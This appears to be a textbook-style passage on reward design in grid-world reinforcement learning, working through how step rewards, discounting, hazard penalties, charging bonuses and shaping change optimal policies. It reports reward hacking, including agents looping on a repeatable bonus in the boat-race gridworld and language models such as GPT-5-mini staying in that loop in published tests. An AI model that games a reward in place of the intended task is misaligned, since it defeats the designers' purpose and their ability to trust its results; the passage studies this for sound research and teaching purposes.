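In the slippery grid, lowering the discount factor γ also makes the robot take more risk, as a larger step penalty does. With a zero step reward and no discounting, the policy that takes no risks is optimal, however long it takes. With the step reward still zero and γ = 0.95, the best move in every cell is the same as with a step reward of −0.04 and no discounting. At γ = 0.9, the robot in B takes the shortcut.

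However, a large enough step penalty makes the robot take the −1 exit, while discounting alone never does, because the robot can push against a wall forever and receive 0, which is better than −1.

Combining a negative step reward with discounting makes the robot hurry more than either would alone. With exit rewards of +10 and −10 and Jueng's step reward of −0.1, the undiscounted robot takes no risks anywhere in the grid. Adding Jueng's γ of 0.95 makes the robot in B go up through D, with a 12.2% chance of ending at the bad exit.

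A discount factor also makes a small positive step reward less likely to keep the robot from exiting. Collecting a step reward r forever is worth r/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.95 a +1 exit is still worth more as long as r is below 0.05. For a +10 goal the limit is 0.5.

### When a distant goal is not worth reaching

With reliable moves, a step cost c and a discount factor below 1, walking straight to the goal has the return

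V = γⁿ⁻¹ × (G + c/(1 − γ)) − c/(1 − γ)

The term c/(1 − γ) is the total discounted penalty for walking forever. In the nine-cell grid, where G = 10, c = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, this term is 2. The goal is four moves from the start along the middle row, so the formula gives 0.857 × 12 − 2 = 8.29, as before.

If waiting costs as much as walking and the run has no other way to end, a positive goal is worth reaching from any distance. The return may be negative, but never arriving is worse. That changes if the robot can stand still for free, like Knox's parked car with its return of 0. The goal then has a maximum range:

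| Goal | Step reward | Furthest goal worth reaching, no discounting | Furthest goal worth reaching, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0 | No limit | No limit |
| +10 | −0.1 | 100 moves | 35 moves |
| +10 | −1 | 10 moves | 8 moves |
| +1 | −0.04 | 25 moves | 16 moves |

A robot with the second table would set off for a goal 30 moves away but stay put if the goal were 40 moves away. The designer would never see this on a small test grid.

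A nearer but smaller goal can have the same effect. In *Discount factor influence to policy estimation analysis*, Kostlivá, Straka and Švarný use a corridor of four cells, A to D, to study the values of γ at which the policy changes. The exits at A and D are worth 10 and 6, and entering B or C gives −1. From C, the robot can collect the 6 immediately, or enter B for −1 and collect the 10 one step later. The larger exit is better only if −1 + 10γ > 6, so γ must be above 0.7. Below that, the robot takes the smaller reward.

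A time limit can also put a goal out of reach. Russell and Norvig point out that in the 4×3 grid, a robot in B with three moves left has to go up to have any chance of reaching the +1 exit, while one with a hundred moves left has time to take the long way round. The best move depends on how many moves remain, so a policy based only on the robot's position can't always give the best move. The time limit also limits the total penalty for failing to reach an exit. Hahsler stops simulated runs after 100 moves, and a policy with randomly chosen moves scored exactly −4 in all 1,000 runs. That total comes from 100 steps at −0.04 each and is four times the loss at the −1 exit.

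## Forbidden zones: why a penalty is a price

A penalty for entering a forbidden cell is added to the same sum as the step rewards and the goal reward, so the robot does best to enter the cell whenever entry gains more reward elsewhere than the penalty subtracts. The penalty therefore puts a price on entry rather than forbidding it, and a designer who writes −10 usually hasn't worked out when the robot should enter.

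### The cost of one crossing

Suppose that entering the forbidden cell gives a reward P lower than entering an ordinary one, that the run continues afterwards and that there is no discounting. A detour of six extra steps at −1 each lowers the total reward by 6, so the robot takes it only if P exceeds 6. At P = 5 it crosses the forbidden cell, and its total reward is 1 higher than if it had taken the detour.

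In the nine-cell grid, going round the forbidden cell takes two more steps than crossing it, and each extra step has a reward of −0.1. Without discounting, any reward below −0.3 for the forbidden cell keeps the robot out, whether the goal is worth +10 or +100. Discounting raises the penalty needed, because the detour delays the goal. At γ = 0.95 with a goal of +10, crossing a cell worth −F returns 9.5 − F and going round returns 8.29, so F has to exceed 1.21. A reward of −10 for the forbidden cell is well beyond that threshold. If the designer raises the goal to +100 and changes nothing else, the threshold rises to about 9.55, and −10 barely keeps the robot out.

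The robot also receives the penalty for each forbidden cell it enters, rather than once per intrusion. It loses P for clipping a corner of the zone and 3P for walking through a part three cells wide. That suits a flower bed, where every step does damage, but not an alarmed area, where the first step does all the harm. There, the robot may take a long detour inside the building to cross fewer alarmed cells, even though it sets off the same alarm either way.

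### When a slip can put the robot in the hazard

When moves can slip, a penalty for entering a hazard also counts against routes that only risk entering it. Suppose the short route runs beside a terminal hazard for three moves, and on each move the robot has a 0.1 chance of slipping in. It gets past with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so it falls in with probability 0.271. A detour avoids the hazard but takes four extra steps.

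Let L be the loss from falling in, which is the penalty plus the return the robot would have earned after getting past. With a step cost of c, the detour is better when

0.271 × L > 4c

| Step cost | Cost of the detour | L must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 4 | 14.8 |

With rewards of +1 for the goal and −1 for the hazard, L is close to 2 at the lower step cost, and the robot goes around the hazard. At a step cost of 1, L is at most 2, far below 14.8, so the robot takes the route with a 27% chance of falling in.

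A more reliable robot needs a larger penalty to keep it off the short route. If the chance of a slip is 0.01 per move, the short route carries a risk of about 3%. At a step cost of 1, the loss then has to exceed about 135 before the detour is worth taking.

This calculation ignores the step penalties a robot avoids when it falls in early, so it slightly understates the short route's return. Including them raises the two thresholds to about 0.67 and 16.8. For example, with rewards of +10 for the goal, −10 for the hazard and −1 per step, and five moves left to the goal after the hazard, the return still to come is 6, so L is 16. The simple formula favours the detour, but the short route has the higher exact expected return, at −0.775 compared with −1. The formula also ignores discounting, slips away from the hazard that lengthen the route, and any risk on the detour. Solving the Bellman equation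 accounts for all of these.

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) tested penalties on a small grid with a lava cell. The agent received +1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 per step, and a random action replaced its chosen one 25% of the time. With small lava penalties, the agent learned policies that ended in the lava, and with large ones it took longer to learn. The paper also tested an agent that estimated its own penalty while learning. As the probability of a random action rose from 0 to 0.5, this agent settled on larger penalties and longer, safer routes.

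They conclude that more randomness calls for a larger penalty, but this describes what their agent estimated rather than the smallest penalty that would have worked. The detour example shows that the smallest effective penalty can fall as slips become more likely.

### Hazards that end the run

If the run continues after the robot enters the hazard, the robot receives the penalty but can still reach the goal. If the run ends there, the robot also loses the rest of the return. In the nine-cell grid, the undiscounted return is 9.7 for going around the hazard and 0 for crossing it. If the forbidden cell ended the run, crossing would return −10, and the gap would widen from 9.7 to 19.7 with the same penalty in the table.

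The return still to come can also be negative, in which case ending the run early can give a higher return than finishing the task. With a goal of +10, a step reward of −1 and 25 ordinary cells on the way, finishing returns −15, so a terminal hazard worth −10 is the better choice. The same could happen on the 52-step drone route if an invalid cell ended the flight. In general, a −10 hazard that ends the run stops deterring the robot once the route to the +10 goal has more than 20 ordinary cells at −1 each, or 200 at −0.1 each. A hazard that lets the run continue doesn't create this incentive, since the robot still has to travel to the goal afterwards.

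An example from Nangue Tasse and colleagues shows how chance can raise the penalty needed to keep an agent out of an unsafe state. The agent starts between the unsafe state, one move away, and a middle state that leads to the goal. Each move gives a reward of −1. When moves are reliable, the goal is two moves away, so the penalty for the unsafe state has to exceed 2. Now suppose each move fails with probability p. A failed move from the middle state leaves the agent where it is, so it needs 1/(1 − p) attempts on average to reach the goal from there. The penalty then has to exceed 1 + 1/(1 − p), which is 2.33 at p = 0.25 and 11 at p = 0.9. The required penalty grows because the route to the goal takes longer on average, even though the unsafe state is no worse than before.

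### When standing still becomes the best policy

A designer might respond by making every hazard penalty very large. This works if the robot has a risk-free route, but if every route carries some risk, a large enough penalty makes it optimal not to set out.

Suppose the three moves beside the hazard are the only way to the goal, reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, steps give 0, and the robot can stay where it is for a return of 0. The expected return from setting out is 0.729 × 10 − 0.271 × H, where H is the hazard penalty, which is positive only if H is below about 26.9. If a designer raises the penalty from 20 to 30 to be safe, the robot will stay where it is.

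This happens only if the total penalty for waiting is small. If each step of waiting carries a penalty of 0.1 and there is no discounting, the total grows without limit, so a robot that can eventually reach the goal does better to try. With γ = 0.95, the total penalty for waiting forever is only 2, and a large enough hazard penalty outweighs it, so the robot does better to wait.

Standing still may be the right answer. If the chance of falling in really is 27% and the hazard is a stairwell, most owners would rather the robot stayed put. Standing still is a mistake when the risk is acceptable under the true objective, or when the risk comes from the robot's inexperience and would shrink with practice.

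The second case arises during training, when an inexperienced agent crashes often and so may learn to avoid the whole area before it learns to move through it safely. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes agents that were penalized for failures early in learning and learned policies that avoided the water in their environment but never finished the task. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) raised the penalty for simulated robots and saw fewer safety violations but slower gains in reward.

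### Reading the accepted crash risk off a reward function

Knox and colleagues turned the idea of a price into a test for published reward functions, as one of several checks they applied to research on autonomous driving. The test compares three drives: one that reaches its destination, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. The reward function gives each a return G. The indifference point is the chance of success p at which driving and staying parked score equally:

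G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

A policy with a lower chance of success scores worse than a car that never leaves. To compare this with human drivers, Knox and colleagues convert p into kilometres per collision:

km per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the drive

The fraction is the number of successful drives for each crash, and the 0.5 is there because the crashed car covered half the distance.

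For example, returns of 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash give p = 5/6, or five successful drives per crash. If each drive is 10 km long, driving scores as well as staying parked even with one collision every 55 km. Raising that threshold to a million kilometres per collision on the same drives would require a crash return of about −1,000,000. With a goal of +10, penalties such as −10 or −100 are far too small to reflect how people judge road safety.

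Knox and colleagues were able to calculate the three returns for nine published reward functions. Seven of them give the crash a higher return than staying parked, so under these functions even a car that is certain to crash should set out. The rewards it gains by driving half the route, or the penalties it avoids by leaving its parking space, outweigh the collision penalty.

The other two rank the drives correctly but allow far too much risk. For comparison, Knox and colleagues used US figures for police-reported collisions, from the safest age group (50 to 60) to the least safe (16 to 17). They also estimated the rate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old by multiplying the teenage crash risk by 37. A driver who crashes 2,000 times as often as that drunk teenager would be acceptable under even the most cautious of the nine reward functions.

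Some of the comparison is rough. The drunk-driving figure is an estimate, police reports miss minor collisions, and one of the nine functions was written for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. The returns also leave out the discounting that most of the projects used in training. An error in any of these would have to be enormous to eliminate a 2,000-fold gap. The test doesn't show how often the trained cars crashed, because it examines the reward function and not the learned policy.

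One objection is that a realistic collision penalty would stop the car from learning to drive. Early in training the car drives badly, so staying parked would earn more reward than driving, and the car would never get the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. They object to leaving the penalty low for good. The penalty that gets a beginner moving depends on the beginner's skill, which has no bearing on the acceptable risk of a crash.

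### When a finite penalty is enough

A finite penalty can still keep a robot out completely if it exceeds the most that the robot could gain by entering. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove that such a penalty exists under four conditions:

- Every action has a certain outcome.
- Rewards are bounded, and the agent discounts them.
- The robot starts in a state from which it can avoid failure forever.
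- Once failure has become unavoidable, it happens within a fixed number of steps.

When the penalty is above the threshold, the optimal policy never fails and has the highest return among policies that never fail. Raising the penalty further, even to a huge value, has no effect because the robot never incurs it. But if every route is risky, a huge penalty can keep the robot from moving at all.

The fourth condition concerns states that are not failures themselves but lead to one whatever the robot does. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car that is already too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. They also derive a simple formula for a sufficient penalty. Suppose that an unsafe action leads to failure within H steps, and that after a failure the agent receives −C at every step forever. At best, the agent collects the highest possible reward, r_max, for H steps before the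 −C begins. At worst, an agent that stays safe collects the lowest reward, r_min, forever. The safe choice is always better if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between −0.1 and +10, this gives the following values:

| Steps until failure (H) | C must exceed, γ = 0.95 | C must exceed, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 6.9 | about 10,300 |
| 20 | 18.2 | about 10.6 million |

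The formula is conservative, since it allows for an agent that earns the goal reward at every step until it fails. But the required penalty does grow with H, because a distant penalty counts for little and must be very large to affect the decision that makes failure unavoidable. In an ordinary grid, where the robot can turn around at any time, H is 1 and the problem hardly arises.

Massiani and colleagues show the same effect with a simulated satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. With γ = 0.6 and a reward of 1 for reaching a stable orbit and 0 for everything else, any positive penalty was enough. They then gave the satellite a reward of 1 whenever it was near the right height, whatever its speed. A satellite moving too fast to be saved could collect rewards on its way to failure, so the penalty had to rise to 111. Another scheme, which penalised high speed and the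 use of thrusters, needed a penalty of 136. They advise penalising the earliest event that makes failure certain. For a robot on a shelf, that is when it drives over the edge rather than when it hits the floor.

The result also holds for failures that do not end the run, but the threshold is higher because the robot can go on collecting rewards afterwards. This case requires discounting, because without it a bonus that the robot can collect again and again beyond a forbidden cell would outweigh any finite penalty.

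#### When some risk is acceptable

The proof covers only tasks where the acceptable risk is zero. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which a designer is willing to let the agent take a risky action 10% of the time. The action has a reward of 1, the penalty follows one step later, and γ is 0.1. The best policy always takes the risk if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every frequency from 0% to 100% is optimal, so nothing makes the agent settle on 10%. A designer who wants to cap the risk needs a separate constraint. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, describes an outright ban as the limiting case in which the penalty for failure is infinite.

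#### When actions have random outcomes

A large enough penalty can sometimes keep an agent out of a forbidden state even when outcomes are random. In Russell and Norvig's slippery grid, a robot can avoid the −1 exit with certainty by pushing against walls, but at the usual step reward of −0.04, the extra steps would lower its expected return more than the risk does. Without discounting, the step rewards at which the best policy changes scale with the gap between the two exit rewards, so lowering the bad exit from −1 to about −2.6 makes the robot take no risks. With a step reward of −1, the bad exit would have to be about −90.

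Where no route is completely safe, the most that a penalty can do is make the robot choose the least risky one. Nangue Tasse and colleagues give a sufficient penalty for this, for terminal hazards and undiscounted returns:

penalty > (r_max − r_min) × D / C

Here D is the longest expected time to the end of a run under any policy that is sure to finish. C, which is unrelated to the C in the previous formula, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. The smaller that effect, the larger the penalty has to be. The bound can be higher than necessary, although they describe it as exact. In their example with p = 0.25, the bound is 4, but any penalty above 2.33 works.

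Calculating this bound requires comparing every policy in every state, and *RLSW 2024 ROSARL Poster* (2024) reports that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, therefore use an estimate. The agent tracks the highest and lowest state values it has learned so far and uses their difference as the penalty. Thomas and colleagues also sketch a formula for random outcomes, but under their own definitions its denominator is negative, so it gives no usable penalty.

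The designer does not always want the robot to take the least risky route however long it takes, because the robot would then walk for an hour to reduce its risk from 0.2% to 0.1%. Massiani and colleagues expect that penalising failure will make the policy worse at the task when the robot cannot rule failure out, and they suggest limiting the risk instead.

#### When the algorithm rewards randomness

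The proof also assumes that the agent maximises only the return. Some algorithms use entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for varied behaviour, and a setting called the temperature controls the size of that bonus. The resulting policy gives every action, including unsafe ones, some probability. If an unsafe action is worth 10 less than the only alternative, the agent takes it about 0.005% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 12% of the time at a temperature of 5.

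Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove in *Viability of Future Actions* that a policy that samples its actions is never completely safe under a finite penalty, although a large enough penalty brings the risk as close to zero as the designer likes. On a grid with a cliff, they found that a high enough temperature outweighed any fixed penalty, so the penalty has to rise with the temperature. If the robot instead always takes the most probable action after training, a finite penalty can make it completely safe.

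The bonus also tends to keep the agent away from cliffs, because it has fewer safe actions to vary between near the edge. In tests, the trained policies coped better with unexpected disturbances. But when Massiani and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot with a penalty of 500 for unhealthy states such as falling over, in some high-temperature runs the robot learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright.

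## Charging cells: bonuses that can be collected again and again

The robot can collect the goal reward only once, because reaching the goal ends the run. Entering a charging cell usually does not end the run, so the robot can return and collect the bonus again, and even a small bonus can add up to more than the goal reward.

### When the robot parks on the charger

Suppose the charger gives a bonus b for every step the robot spends on it, including steps on which the robot stays where it is. As with a positive step reward, collecting it forever is worth b/(1 − γ). If ordinary steps bring 0, walking to a goal worth G that is d moves away is worth γᵈ⁻¹G, so the robot parks when

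b > (1 − γ) × γᵈ⁻¹ × G

For a goal of +10, the bonus has to exceed these amounts:

| Moves from charger to goal | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Raising the discount factor γ makes the endless bonuses add up to more, while lowering it makes a distant goal count for less. For a goal 20 moves away, moving γ in either direction from 0.95 makes parking more attractive relative to reaching the goal.

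Only one detail of the reward table keeps the robot in the nine-cell grid from parking on the charger. The robot receives +0.5 when it enters the charging cell, but −0.1 when it bumps into the edge and stays put. A programmer could easily have the code look up the reward of whatever cell the robot occupies after each move instead. A robot on the charger could then push against the bottom edge and collect +0.5 every time. At γ = 0.95 that is worth 0.5/0.05 = 10, the same as the goal, so the robot heads for whichever is closer. The charger is three moves from the start, and the goal is four moves away by the safe route. Parking on the charger therefore returns 8.83, against 8.29 for reaching the goal, even though the charging entry is still +0.5.

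A limit on the length of a run caps the total bonus, but the cap can be high. With 100 steps and no discounting, an agent that stays on a charging cell worth 0.5 per step collects 50, and any bonus above 0.1 per step adds up to more than the +10 reward for reaching the goal.

### When the robot shuttles

If the bonus comes only on entry, the robot has to step off the charger and back on to collect it again. Stepping onto an ordinary cell costs c, and stepping back brings b one move later. Each cycle therefore adds γb − c, valued at the start of that cycle, and takes two moves. Repeating it forever is worth

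(γb − c)/(1 − γ²)

In the nine-cell grid, cycling at the charger forever returns (0.475 − 0.1)/0.0975 = 3.85, well below the 8.83 for walking from the charger to the goal, so the robot leaves. Without discounting it would never leave, because each cycle adds 0.4.

The bonus needed to keep the robot shuttling falls as the goal gets further away. For γ = 0.95 and a goal of +10:

| Moves from charger to goal | Bonus must exceed, step reward 0 | Bonus must exceed, step reward −0.1 |
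|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

With the nine-cell table, a robot on a charger 15 moves from the goal walks to the goal, but a robot on a charger 16 moves away shuttles back and forth forever, repeatedly collecting the charging bonus.

The charger in the nine-cell grid is three moves from the goal. The threshold for shuttling there is 1.01, the same as for a single charging stop on the way from the start, because a stop and a round of shuttling each delay the goal by two moves and earn one bonus. If the delay is worthwhile once, it is worthwhile again, because the robot is back in the same cell with the same rewards ahead. A longer detour needs an even larger bonus. So with reliable moves and otherwise ordinary cells, no bonus makes the robot detour for one charge and then continue to the goal. It either takes a shortest route,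 passing the charger only if the charger lies on one, or never reaches the goal.

### The boat race

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test built around such a loop. An agent moves around a square track with four arrow tiles that point clockwise. It receives +3 for entering an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow and −1 for every step, and the run lasts 100 steps. The designers want it to complete laps as fast as possible, which they measure with a hidden score equal to clockwise motion minus counter-clockwise motion.

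The arrow tiles alternate with plain ones, so a lap takes eight moves. The agent can also step onto one arrow tile, step back and repeat:

| Eight moves | Rewards in order | Total reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clockwise lap | +2, −1, +2, −1, +2, −1, +2, −1 | +4 | +8 |
| Back and forth on one arrow tile | +2, −1, +2, −1, +2, −1, +2, −1 | +4 | 0 |

Looping and racing earn the same reward at every move, so their returns are equal under any discount factor. Any extra penalty for a counter-clockwise move, however small, would make racing the better choice.

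Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, which use neural networks instead of a Q-table. Both learned to move back and forth, collecting high rewards without completing the race. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) used the hidden score to train ten well-behaved agents for this track, because an agent trained on the reward alone discovers the loop by itself.

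The grid is a simple version of a problem in the video game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions* notes that the game does not directly reward progress around the course. Repeatable rewards also explain why a simulated bicycle rode in circles and why another agent drinks forever.

Language models have recently been tested on the boat race, with less clear results. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) gave models the grid and the available moves without explaining the rewards, and stopped each run at 50 steps. GPT-5-mini entered the two-cell loop and stayed in it even after writing that it was oscillating. It averaged 9.43 in reward and 12.66 on the hidden score. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged 24.07 in reward and 48.42 on the hidden score. Since 50 steps can return at most 25 in reward, Qwen collected nearly all that was available.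 GPT-5-mini's behaviour resembles the loop that A2C and Rainbow learned, but it was a poor way to maximise the reward in this table.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) reports a similarly doubtful case of reward hacking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed clockwise laps by default, for a reward of 10 over 20 steps. After it reflected on its rewards for three rounds, its median reward was −5 and its hidden score was −10. The model earned less reward than before, so the reward table cannot have favoured the change.

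### What a table of positions cannot express

A designer who sees a robot shuttling might give the charging bonus only when the battery is low. But a Q-table indexed only by position has one Q-value for each move from the charging cell, whatever the charge, so the robot has to treat a full battery and a nearly empty one alike. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, treats the Markov property as a requirement on the state, so the state should include the battery level if it affects what happens next.

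Adding the battery level to the state makes it possible to give a bonus only when charge is low, but looping for the bonus may still be the best policy. Suppose the charger in the nine-cell grid gives its bonus only after the robot has made nine moves since the last charge. The robot can wander for nine moves and collect the bonus on the tenth. This slows the loop, so at γ = 0.95 the bonus must exceed about 6.8 for looping to beat going to the goal, compared with 1.01 when every entry earns the bonus. Without discounting, any bonus above 0.9 is enough.

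Once the state includes the battery, however, the designer can remove the bonus. Suppose entering the charger gives a reward of −0.1, like entering any ordinary cell, and refills the battery. Each move uses one unit of charge, and the run ends if the battery empties anywhere except on the charger or the goal. The route through the middle row takes four moves, while the route through the charger takes six and reaches the charger on the third.

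| Charge at the start | Return by the middle row | Return through the charger |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units or more | 8.29 | 7.29 |
| 3 units | −0.29 | 7.29 |

With three units of charge, the robot on the middle row runs out one move short of the goal. The optimal policy therefore charges when the battery is low and otherwise goes straight to the goal, even though the reward table has no entry for charging. Losing the +10 is a large enough penalty for running flat. A second visit to the charger would only add steps, so the robot no longer loops back to it.

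Adding a battery level from 0 to 10 units to the state makes the Q-table eleven times as large, and the robot has to learn each combination of position and battery level separately. A position-only table is smaller, but the robot then has to follow the same route in every run. If some runs start with three units and the rest with a full battery, the best single route goes through the charger when more than about 12% of runs start low. Below that share, the best route skips the charger, and every low-battery run fails.

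*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* also leaves out the charging bonus and penalises a low battery instead. The designers set a target rate of 1% for low-battery violations, and the size of the penalty adjusts during training to meet that target.

#### A drone that loses reward for charging

Niaraki, Roghair and Jannesari (2019), in *Visual Exploration and Energy-aware Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning*, went further and penalized charging. Their drone uses a Q-table to learn to search a grid for objects in different winds. It receives −30 for recharging, −100 for running flat, which ends the run, and +100 for finding all the objects. Leaving aside the smaller rewards, running flat is 200 worse than success, so a charging stop is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of running flat by more than 15 percentage points.

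In the strongest headwind, every path that skipped the charger ended with a flat battery, and the drone learned to recharge. At half that wind speed, Q-learning found a path to the more distant object that required no recharging.

Niaraki and colleagues describe the battery level as part of the state, but the Q-table they report has 17,640 entries, which is 441 cells times five winds times eight actions, with no factor for battery level. If the table does omit battery level, the drone cannot learn to charge when its battery is low, but it can learn to charge when the headwind is strong. That works here because every run starts from the same cell with a full battery, so the wind largely determines how much charge is left.

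They also saw the drone step back and forth between neighbouring cells after finding an object. The drone receives a reward only for newly detected objects, so this loop earned nothing. They attribute the loop to the Q-values of moves leading to that cell, which rise when the drone finds the object and then draw it back. A state that recorded which objects the drone had already found would let it learn that a second visit earns no reward.

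Instead, they barred the drone from repeating the same action in the same cell during a run. This stops the oscillation but can leave the drone in a corner with no permitted move, which ends the run with −200. The permitted moves also depend on the drone's earlier path, which the state does not include. A bonus given only on first entry, as in the student warehouse project, has a similar problem unless the state records whether the robot has already collected the bonus.

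### Sutton and Barto's recycling robot

The recycling robot in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* is a simple example of the charging decision. The robot collects empty cans in an office, and its state is only its battery level, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go back to recharge.

The robot gets +1 for each can and 0 for recharging. Searching finds more cans than waiting but uses the battery. A search may take the battery from high to low, or from low to empty. If the battery runs out, someone has to rescue the robot, which then starts again with a high battery. The reward for that step is −3, and the robot gets no cans.

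Sutton and Barto leave the other quantities as symbols. Suppose a search brings in 2 cans on average, waiting brings in 1, half of all searches leave the battery at its current level, and γ = 0.9. Let F be the penalty for running flat, and let H and L be the values of the high-battery and low-battery states.

If the robot always recharges when low, then

L = 0.9H

H = 2 + 0.9 × (0.5H + 0.5L) = 2 + 0.855H

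This gives H = 2/0.145 = 13.79 and L = 12.41. Now suppose that the robot searches once with a low battery and then goes back to this policy. Half the time the battery lasts, and the robot gets 2 and stays low. The other half it runs flat, loses F and ends up high:

0.5 × (2 + 0.9 × 12.41) + 0.5 × (−F + 0.9 × 13.79) = 12.79 − 0.5F

With a low battery, searching is worth 12.79 − 0.5F and recharging is worth 12.41, so searching is better only if the penalty F is below about 0.76. With Sutton and Barto's penalty of 3, searching is worth 11.29, so the robot recharges. Waiting is never the best choice here. It is worth 12.17 with a low battery and 13.41 with a high one.

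Without the rescue penalty F, the robot would never choose to recharge. A search that runs the battery flat would leave it with a high battery and no cans after one step, just as recharging does, while a successful search would bring in cans. If the true objective includes the time of the person who carries the robot back, F has to include that time, because nothing else in the model accounts for it.

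A penalty of 3 is not always enough either. If the battery survives a low-battery search with probability β, searching is better when

F < 0.76 × β/(1 − β)

At β = 0.8 the threshold is about 3.03, so under the −3 penalty the robot keeps searching on a low battery and needs a rescue after one in five of those searches. A better battery makes each search safer, but it can also make low-battery searches worthwhile, so a robot that never ran flat starts to do so regularly.

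The discount factor affects this threshold much less than it affects the one for a parked robot. With β back at 0.5, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the threshold only from 0.76 to 0.68. The same change lowers the bonus needed to make parking next to a +10 goal worthwhile from 1 to 0.1.

### Four reward functions for warehouse robots

In a real warehouse, a robot cannot carry anything while it charges. *Reinforcement Learning for AMR Charging Decisions* (Bischoff, Rinciog and Meyer, 2025) tests how the reward affects this trade-off in a simulated warehouse for paper products, with 40 robots and three charging stations. After each transport job, the agent decides whether the robot should charge and to what level, but a robot below about 20% charge must do so.

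The agent learns with PPO, using two small neural networks instead of a Q-table. Each network has two layers of 64 units. The input includes battery levels, free charging stations and the number of waiting orders, which together have far too many combinations for a table.

The true objective is a short average service time, the time from an order's arrival to its completion. Bischoff and colleagues compared four rewards:

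- Basic1 is the negative of the average service time so far.
- Basic2 is the negative of the number of waiting orders.
- LightShaped combines the two and adds a bonus for having robots free while orders are waiting.
- FullyShaped starts from the waiting orders, adds a bonus for charging when no orders are waiting and a station is free, and penalises charging at bad moments.

They tested each trained agent with and without an interruption rule, which calls robots with more than 50% charge back to work when orders are waiting and no other robot is free. The results are averages over the weeks of order data that they had not used for training:

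| Charging strategy | Service time without interruption | Service time with interruption |
|---|---|---|
| LightShaped | 589 s | 582 s |
| Basic2 | 675 s | 602 s |
| FullyShaped | 720 s | 582 s |
| Basic1 | 4,898 s | 5,027 s |
| Best fixed rule | 702 s | 628 s |

Basic1 rewards the true objective most directly, as the standard advice recommends, but its service times were about eight times as long as those of LightShaped. The LightShaped policy would score better under Basic1 too, so Basic1 seems to rank the two policies correctly, and the failure occurred in training. Performance under Basic1 was good at first, then declined after about 200,000 of the 4 million training steps and never recovered. This is probably because the average covers every order completed so far. After thousands of orders, one badly timed charge barely changes it, and the agent gets little information about which decision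 caused the delay.

Basic1, Basic2 and LightShaped share choices and training conditions, so the differences between them can reasonably be attributed to the reward, although Bischoff and colleagues report only the best model from each. FullyShaped is harder to judge because its agent could choose only a full charge or none, and it trained with the interruption rule switched on. Without that rule, its queue of outgoing orders peaked at 346, above the warehouse's limit of 330.

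FullyShaped is also the only one of the four that gives a bonus for charging. Without interruptions, its robots had an average charge of 80%, against 62% under LightShaped. The bonus may have encouraged unnecessary charging, but having to charge to 100% every time would also keep batteries fuller. The agent could not keep a robot parked at a charger forever, because it could not choose a target below the robot's current charge and made its next decision only after another transport job.

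## Which changes to a table leave the best policy unchanged

When an agent learns slowly, designers often add a reward for making progress. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried this with a simulated bicycle that had to learn to balance and then ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. If the goal is far away, each lap takes the bicycle about 40 to 100 metres closer, which is rewarded, and then the same distance back, which is not punished.

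An extra reward like this, added to guide learning rather than to measure the outcome, is called a shaping reward. Some shaping rewards change the optimal policy, as this one did, but others provably cannot.

### A bonus for moving the right way

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the bicycle's problem to four cells in a row with a goal at the right-hand end. Entering the goal gives +100, every other move gives −1, and there is no discounting. To encourage the agent to go right, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each rightward move between non-goal cells.

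| Table | Move right | Move left | One move right and one back | First cell straight to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| Bonus of 3 for moving right | +2 | −1 | +1 | 106 |
| Same bonus, and −3 for moving left | +2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

In the original table, each move back and forth lowers the return by 2. With the bonus, it raises the return by 1, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each move to the left fixes this. Every run from the first cell to the goal then scores 9 more than in the original table, however much the agent wanders, so the ranking of these runs doesn't change.

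*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) proves that a bonus for moving closer to the goal, with no penalty for moving away, adds reward to every loop in which the agent's distance from the goal changes. Discounting limits the total but may not make it small. In the paper's 9×9 grid with γ = 0.99, moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells forever earns about 2.0 in bonuses, comparable to the return for reaching the goal.

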